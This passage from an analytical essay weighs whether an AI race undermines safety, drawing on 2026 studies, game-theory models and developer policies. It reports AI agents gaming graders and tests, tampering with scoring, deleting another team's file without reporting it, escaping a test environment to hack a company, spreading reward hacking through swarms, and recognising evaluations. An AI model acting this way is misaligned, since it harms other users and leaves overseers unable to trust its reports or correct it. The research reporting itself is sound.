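Developers also choose what kind of system to build, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that racing states might take quicker but more dangerous routes to superintelligence. For example, a project might have to choose between two designs. One reasons in plain English, which its overseers can read, while the other learns 30 per cent faster but reasons in strings of numbers that mean nothing to people. A cautious director might accept the slower design in order to keep watching for bad intentions, but a director with a mandate to win would find that hard to justify. This part of the argument fails if developers lose no speed by keeping an AI's reasoning readable, and Carlsmith lists the amount they lose as one of the unknowns.

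Competition can also favour reckless developers. Rendall and colleagues write that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so the people who ignore safety may finish first. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count probably exaggerates the problem today, since few of those programmes could afford the data centres that frontier systems now require.

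The problem can arise even when every team is careful. If ten teams each estimate the risk of the same system, some will guess too low, and the team with the lowest estimate will go first. Researchers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It would exist without a race, but a race makes it worse because the other nine teams then feel they have to follow.

### If the end of the race is very fast

These effects apply to a race at any speed, but a sudden jump in AI capability would make them worse. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires such a jump. By the time one country builds superintelligence, its rivals will have powerful AI of their own, and the new system must defeat that AI, their armed forces, and any coalition that might form against it. An intelligence explosion is the most likely way for a front-runner to gain that large a lead, and it would leave very little time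 for safety work.

Suppose again that successive generations of automated researchers last twelve months, six months, three months and six weeks. If 200 people work on safety throughout, they put in 200 researcher-years during the first generation but only about 25 during the fourth, when the system is most dangerous. If a control method stopped working at the start of the fourth generation, they would have six weeks to replace it.

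A project with no rivals could decide not to start the next generation of AI. With a rival a month behind, a mandate to win would make stopping hardest at that point, because a month's pause could let the rival win.

### Evidence from 2026

Recent experiments suggest that developers have not solved alignment, so a race could disrupt the safety work that remains.

The most revealing study is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI. It concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an automatic grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically,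 so ordinary testing can't tell them apart.

The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor.

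The experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so more training had widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was mostly honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that its developers preferred the opposite.

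OpenAI had not given these versions any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The strength of the trend also varied from test to test. But Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because developers are using far more reinforcement learning and pleasing the grader works on almost any task. If so, reinforcement learning, a leading way of making models more capable, also tends to make them worse aligned, and a project in a hurry has a strong reason to use more of it.

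The result also undermines the usual remedies. A model that aims to please graders will do well on an alignment test if it recognises the test. If developers punish it for bad behaviour, it may learn only what that grader dislikes. A patch made in a fortnight can therefore pass every check without fixing the cause of the behaviour.

Other evidence comes from cheating on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes cheating rates for 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, the testers asked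 an agent to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. The lowest rates suggest that developers can make cheating rare when they try, but the highest show that a large developer will sell a model without having done so. A race does not ensure that one of the more careful developers will win.

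A low score may also mean either that a model shares its developers' aims or that it has learned to avoid cheating because graders dislike it. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Gray Swan's figures can't show which explanation is right for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a project team with six weeks to decide would be tempted to assume that the model shared its developers' aims.

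Cheating can have more serious results than a deleted file. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The same article describes Anthropic research from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

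All the frontier models that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss cases. It warned that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, because more capable models could find methods that were harder to detect and did more damage.

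There is also evidence that people can still detect and correct the misalignment in today's systems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation organisation METR, covers cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. But no agent managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Developers in a race would have to keep misalignment detectable and correctable as capability rose, with less time and fewer people.

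### Does safety research need speed?

Some developers agree with the racers that alignment research depends on frontier models. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". The o3 experiment supports this, because researchers with only the earlier version would have seen a 16-point gap and might have thought the problem mild.

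This is a good argument against stopping for ever at weak models, but a much weaker one for replacing them every six months. Under this argument, faster replacement loses nothing only if researchers learn everything important from each model in its shorter life. If they made nine-tenths of a year's discoveries in the first six months, replacing the model then would lose them only the remaining tenth.

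The history of o3 suggests that discoveries come more slowly than that. OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and Højmark and colleagues published their findings fifteen months later, in July 2026. They spent part of that time inventing and checking a method, which can be useful for later models too. But inventing methods is part of safety work, and if a new generation of models had arrived every six months, o3 would have been at least two generations behind by the time the method was ready.

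The more serious objection is that AI will do the alignment research. Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers too scarce and slow, and in *AI for AI safety* (2025) he argues for putting as much frontier AI labour as possible into safety. He describes two feedback loops, one in which AI helps make AI more capable and another in which it helps make AI safer. If a million automated researchers can work day and night, a few calendar months may seem unimportant.

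Suppose, again for illustration, that in the earlier example the first generation of models adds nothing to the safety staff's output, the second doubles it, the third multiplies it by four and the fourth by eight. Without a race, the total rises from 800 researcher-years to the equivalent of 3,000. With a race and constant staff it rises from 400 to 1,500, and with half the staff diverted it rises from 200 to 750. Each total nearly quadruples, so automated research could give a racing project enough safety work if alignment turns out to need about 700 researcher-years. But racing still removes half or three-quarters of the work, because the multiplier at each generation depends on the model's quality, which racing does not change. As Carlsmith puts it in his 2026 essay, it still matters how much time the AIs have.

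More than half of the work in this example happens in the last generation before the dangerous one, so extra months are much more useful near the end than at the beginning. Some racers conclude that a country should hurry now and slow down later. That plan requires the country to have a lead and somebody to be willing to use it up.

A racing project could also make up the lost time by running twice as many automated safety researchers. That is easier than hiring people, since it needs only more chips. But the same chips could run automated capability researchers, so the project would still have to choose between safety and winning.

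It would also have to trust the results. Højmark and colleagues point out that when a grader is imperfect, a model optimizing for its approval will produce work that looks correct rather than work that is. Graders of alignment research are bound to be imperfect, because no automatic test can establish that a superintelligence will stay safe. Capability research is easier to check, because researchers can test whether a new model does better on a hard task. Automated researchers might therefore reliably speed up capability work while producing safety work that only looks correct.

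Having AI systems check one another may not be enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in all, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. The figure was 94 per cent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

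The habit also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70 per cent of the time on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen none. A team of automated alignment researchers would share its work in much the same way. Telling agents that passing the visible tests is enough invites cheating, and a careful laboratory would give better instructions. Still, Vaid gives a strong reason for people to inspect the work before other agents build on it, and human inspection is slow.

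None of this makes automated alignment research a bad idea. Carlsmith thinks it is well worth pursuing even if alignment is hard, and he disagrees with campaigners who would drop technical work and push only for restraint. But it would keep faster development from being more dangerous only under three demanding conditions. Safety research would have to accelerate as much as capability research, with a matching share of the chips. Its results would have to be trustworthy, or people would have to check them at the new pace. And somebody would have to be able to stop development when the checks went badly. A rich and well-run project might meet the first two conditions while racing, but it couldn't promise the third without giving up its mandate to win.

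## What formal models say about speed and safety

Many supporters of racing hope that a large lead would let the front-runner slow down for safety and still win. Economists and political scientists have studied this idea in models of competitors who choose how much safety to give up for speed. These models are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from assumptions that both sides might accept, but they can't show how dangerous real AI is, because the modellers choose the numbers.

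### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

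A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*, or how much it minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has 0.7, the laggard has 0.5, and both have an enmity of 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.2. The laggard can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.1. So the laggard cuts its safety, and the leader, expecting this, has to cut its own.

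To see how far the leader must go, call its lead Δ. The laggard draws level by choosing a safety level of *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay if

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win. This is its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*, or total safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. In the example, the safety level is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

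This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither team could do better by changing only its own choice. Yet the leader's expected payoff is only 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05, whereas they would have had 1 and 0.2 if the laggard had conceded and the leader had taken every precaution. The model therefore supports the critics' claim that racing is bad for the racers jointly, but not the stricter claim that a racer would be more secure if it alone held back.

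### What a lead buys

The same formula also gives proponents of racing their best result: a front-runner has less need to cut corners when its rival is further behind. Doubling the lead to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 allows total safety.

The teams in this model receive their capabilities at the start, so nobody gains a lead by racing. The model leaves out the risks a government would run if it neglected safety for three years in order to be careful in the fourth. The leader also uses its whole advantage for safety, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A director with a mandate to win would probably keep some in reserve.

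The derivation also shows that the laggard's enmity, not the leader's, limits the leader's safety. If the laggard's enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a leader 0.2 ahead could choose a safety level of 0.5, the same level it could choose if its lead doubled instead. So the United States could make its own project safer by giving China less reason to fear an American victory. An open race for a decisive advantage would give China more reason to fear one. If the race doubled the American lead but also doubled Chinese enmity, American safety would not improve.

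A moderate advantage over rivals may even raise the risk of disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study players who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a subsidy makes one player's computing power cheap enough, its rivals effectively cannot compete, and it can put its resources into safety until the risk approaches zero. But when better performance makes safety harder to achieve, a smaller subsidy can raise the risk, because the player's performance grows faster than its ability to keep the system safe.

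Proponents can cite the result for the large subsidy, since a well-funded national project might have that sort of dominance, while critics can point to the result for the small one. Jensen and colleagues warn against judging moderate policies by extreme cases. They add that even the large subsidy might not work if the favoured player wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake. A government that hopes for a decisive advantage fits that description.

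The model only partly supports giving the more careful country the lead. If one player thinks safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it is trivially easy, helping the first is safer, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the players differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the less careful one is often better, because a careless player that fell behind would sacrifice more safety to catch up than a careful one would.

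The laggard's reaction matters in other models too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This is reassuring for a country far ahead of a weak rival, but China is not weak and may be more than moderately hostile. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a larger gap between leader and laggard lowered the risk when enmity was low and raised it when enmity was high.

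People seem to behave in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simple race game were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's choices in earlier rounds. This is weak evidence about states, because governments have more to lose than players in an experiment and have more advisers. But it suggests that as the leader becomes safer, the laggard could be more tempted to gamble on unsafe development.

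### Rivals, enmity and skill

Because nobody knows before a race how close it will be, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and calculate the average chance of disaster. A higher µ means that capability matters more relative to risk-taking. When µ is 2, the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice what a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions.

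Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a few illustrative cases:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as first row, but µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same as first row, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capabilities. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

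More recent work supports the finding about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, which makes the race collectively self-defeating.

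According to the same paper, consolidation can also help in some circumstances, which is a point in favour of a single national project. Merging American companies would end the race between them but not the race with China, and Chinese leaders might be more alarmed by one state project than by several firms selling software.

### When knowing more is dangerous

The most surprising result in the original paper, shown in the third row of the table, is that the risk is zero when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and rises as they learn more.

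A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has little reason to cut corners on safety, because it might have won without doing so. A team that knows only its own capability has more reason to cut corners if it is weak, but if only weak teams do so, the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. When every team's capability is public, a strong leader will also cut corners if a rival is just behind. Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so disasters become more common. When enmity is lower, as in the second row, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

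The result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a team has about a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. The original model is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

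Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, since a team might give up safety and still lose. It also changes the finding about information. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. Below that, teams that can see they are far behind tend to stop cutting corners, and this outweighs the extra danger when teams can see they are close.

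Roussel and colleagues also find that technological uncertainty discourages racing. In their main case, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two equally capable states that place no value on losing each have a 50 per cent chance of winning safely if both pause. When uncertainty is low (0.15 on their scale), a state that races alone raises its chance of a safe win to 62 per cent. When uncertainty is higher (0.5), racing alone lowers that chance to 49 per cent, so the state does better by pausing.

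The racers' own rhetoric can therefore make the race less safe, because the more firmly officials believe that a small lead will settle it, the more safety they will give up to gain that lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could increase risk in this way. Well-founded certainty has the same effect, so a race may become more dangerous as it nears its end.

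*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how a race depends on knowing whether a rival has stopped, rather than how strong it is. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed, with some risk of disaster, until they choose to stop for good. If each immediately sees the other stop, neither will go past a certain point. If each finds out only after a long delay, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until disaster is certain.

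When firms only partly trust each other to behave rationally, monitoring that speeds up detection can at first tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes the better choice for both only when detection is faster still. These results still favour the critics who want verified restraint, because publishing how advanced each side's AI is may intensify a close race, while reliable proof that a rival has paused makes it safer to pause too.

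### When speed itself is the choice

Time plays a larger role in the 2026 models. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime, so a slower company reaches each level of capability better prepared. The baseline uses an AI Futures Project scenario in which three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

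If one rule bound all three companies and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent. The gap arises because a racing company accepts another month's delay only if that cuts cumulative hazard, Gan's sum of the monthly rates of risk, by at least 0.083. The common rule requires a cut of only 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize, and a smaller part from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates.

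These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the assumed racing speed, which largely guarantees the result that competition explains most of the hurry. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress in the extra months. Without that progress, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

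The model is more informative about how companies react to policy. When Gan requires all three companies to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, they put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. The voluntary accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not change the incentive to race. Restraint by one company also achieves little, because its rivals slow down only partly. Supporters of racing can fairly use this result against anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone.

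Gan also considers a shared rule that can delay the finish by at most twelve months. It reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, which is a large improvement but still close to even odds. American companies a year ahead of foreign rivals might be in roughly this position if they all agreed to use up their lead. They would reduce the risk much less by racing one another to the end.

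A lead may also stop being useful if the front-runner waits too long to use it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speeds while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and pausing doesn't remove the risk until the threshold catches up.

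A leader only slightly above the threshold may pause and let its rival catch up, and then both can advance in step with safety. A leader far above it will keep racing, because a long wait would sacrifice too much growth while leaving it exposed to danger. This counts against the plan to hurry now and slow down later, because by then the leader may no longer have a reason to slow down.

The same model gives conditions under which racing is a mistake for one firm acting alone. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as one number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), keeping pace with safety cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α,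 unrestrained racing cannot last, because a leader would do better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slowed. Between these two values, either pattern can persist.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Without an agreement, the model supports the strict claim of self-defeat only above 1. Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain at moderate levels of danger. If a firm can hide its progress for six months, and safety advances at half the firm's top speed, it can race in secret and gain three months of development before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies could shorten that delay.

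*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes other assumptions and reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. They suffer it whoever deploys the technology first, so it cancels out when each of them compares moving first with moving second. This result holds only if slowing down does not reduce the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down lowers the risk for both firms, so a large enough danger deters it from racing. Whether the United States could reduce the total risk by slowing down depends on China's response, which can't be predicted from mathematics alone.

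### The assumptions that matter most

In the original model, safety and speed trade off one for one. Jensen and colleagues let the relationship vary, and in some of their cases competition does little harm. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but often crashed, so its makers have to compete on safety too. If frontier AI were like that, the proponents could race with much less worry. But the o3 experiment suggests that some ways of improving AI make it harder to align.

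Most of the models also assume a single winner. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race ends when the first team builds its AI, and the model does not cover what the other teams do next. If an American laboratory won, a Chinese one could finish its own system a few months later. The winner would then have to trust the Chinese system, persuade China to stop, or use force. Even if its lead gave it enough time to make its own AI safe, it might not have enough time to deal with the next one.

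Finally, the original model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by letting the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if both sides tested dangerous systems during the race. The risk rises as the loser's share of responsibility grows, because each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and because the loser is often the weaker team, which takes fewer precautions.

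This weakens the proponents' best result. In the two-team example, a lead of 0.8 lets the leader be completely safe, but the laggard's safety level is then only 0.2. This does no harm in the original model because the laggard never finishes its AI.

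## What developers, war games and past races show

The formal models assume that competitors give up safety for speed. Evidence on whether they really do comes from AI companies, war games and earlier arms races. The companies are the closest case, because they are building the most advanced systems and some have published what they would do if a rival were careless.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

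OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing one. A model with "Critical" capability could open a new route, so it also needs safeguards during development.

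A short section on "marginal risk" says that OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical system in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

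These conditions limit the damage. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous system at 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4 but not to 2. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't then use it to go below 3, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. The clause can therefore let one developer's low standard pull others down towards it, but it can't by itself start a spiral in which developers keep undercutting each other.

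The condition about overall risk makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a second unguarded model adds little risk. But each misaligned model is a separate danger. If two systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent. An honest reading of the condition would rarely let OpenAI relax its protection against misalignment. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, on the advice of an internal safety group, so a company under pressure would itself decide whether the condition was met.

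The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to strain its rules and wanted a way to relax them. It permits the company to lower safeguards but doesn't show whether it has lowered any. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than its rivals in 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*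 reported.

The version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. An appendix ties its promises to delay to the position of its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
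| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
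| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No specific promise, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The first row is a small-scale version of Aschenbrenner's plan, since a developer with a lead uses it to work on safety. The last row is the situation that critics of racing fear most, a close race in which some developers are less cautious than others, and the policy lets the company decide how to respond. That situation also fairly describes the industry in 2026.

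These promises apply to "highly capable" models, a term the policy links to AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for such acceleration, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed. Which row applies is therefore now a practical question. Anthropic would find it hard to show the clear lead that the first row requires while OpenAI and Google are selling models of similar strength.

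Competition only partly explains why Anthropic dropped its original pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the protections it had expected to need at higher levels, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Only the second and third reasons have much to do with racing, since a developer with no rivals would also find testing difficult.

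Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". It weakened the pledge in anticipation, which in a way makes the case more useful as evidence, because the mere prospect of falling behind was enough to prompt the change. But Anthropic has the most to gain from this explanation, since a company that wanted fewer restrictions for commercial reasons would also prefer to blame its rivals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that newspaper accounts of competitive pressure left a lot out but did not seem wrong, and reported that many close observers regarded the change as a broken commitment.

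OpenAI has let a more dramatic promise lapse. In 2018 it said that it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company's new statement of principles, does not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise when it was a small laboratory with few serious competitors. By 2026 several competitors might have met the condition, and keeping the promise could have meant giving up the business.

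Google DeepMind says in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some protections reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar ones. A safeguard against bioweapons advice, for example, is of limited use if people can get the advice freely elsewhere. Any developer can also use this point to justify waiting until the others act.

### Less time for tests

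In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to examine a new model. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

That month, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with the company's faster pace of releases. Automation can make up for some of the lost time, since a machine can try thousands of questions overnight. It is better at checking for known dangers than at finding unexpected ones, and OpenAI said that experts would continue to do slower investigations alongside it. Shorter tests therefore aren't always worse, although the newspaper's sources thought these tests were.

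Anthropic's experience with biology is harder to explain away, because the same problem can arise even when nobody cuts corners. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in a physical laboratory. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The research on o3 ran into the same delay, which leaves a developer to either guess how risky its newest model is or wait for better evidence.

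In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to focus on running tests often instead of improving them. An outsider counting tests would see a cut, though the change may well have improved the assessments.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, gave a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

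By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (both from *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). Robinson's complaint deserves weight because few people were better placed to compare what OpenAI knew about its models with what it published.

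Still, two departures from companies with thousands of employees are weak evidence about a whole industry. People who think the safety work is adequate have no reason to resign over it, so the public hears mostly from one side. A broken culture may also have causes other than a race, such as rapid growth or bad management. OpenAI could easily support its reply by naming a release it had delayed and saying how long the delay lasted and what it lost by waiting. Without such examples, the two accounts are hard to weigh against each other.

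### When competitors keep safeguards

Some developers have given up performance for safety during the race. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. A company that cared only about coming first would not have done this, especially when customers and rivals can compare the scores.

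The sacrifice was real but manageable. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement, and its new model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The company also kept its place in the market, and by 3 December the new model led those with publicly available weights on an index that Sebastian Raschka cites in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But most customers don't need a model that can hack. Moonshot would have faced a harder choice if safety had required giving up a tenth of the model's skill at ordinary programming.

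Competition can even raise standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months of its first policy. It also says the policy forced it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025 at reasonable cost.

Something similar happened with outside scrutiny in autumn 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. About a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

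Under this arrangement, METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redaction may have been responsible, but it kept the public from seeing the best evidence about the speed of the race. None of these assessors can stop a release.

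The companies' record therefore supports a narrower claim than critics usually make. Under competition, developers have kept, copied and sometimes improved safeguards that put little burden on them, but have weakened or dropped promises that might one day require them to stop. The second finding matters more to the self-defeat argument, because if alignment turns out to be hard, a project will need the ability to stop more than any other safeguard.

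### From companies to states

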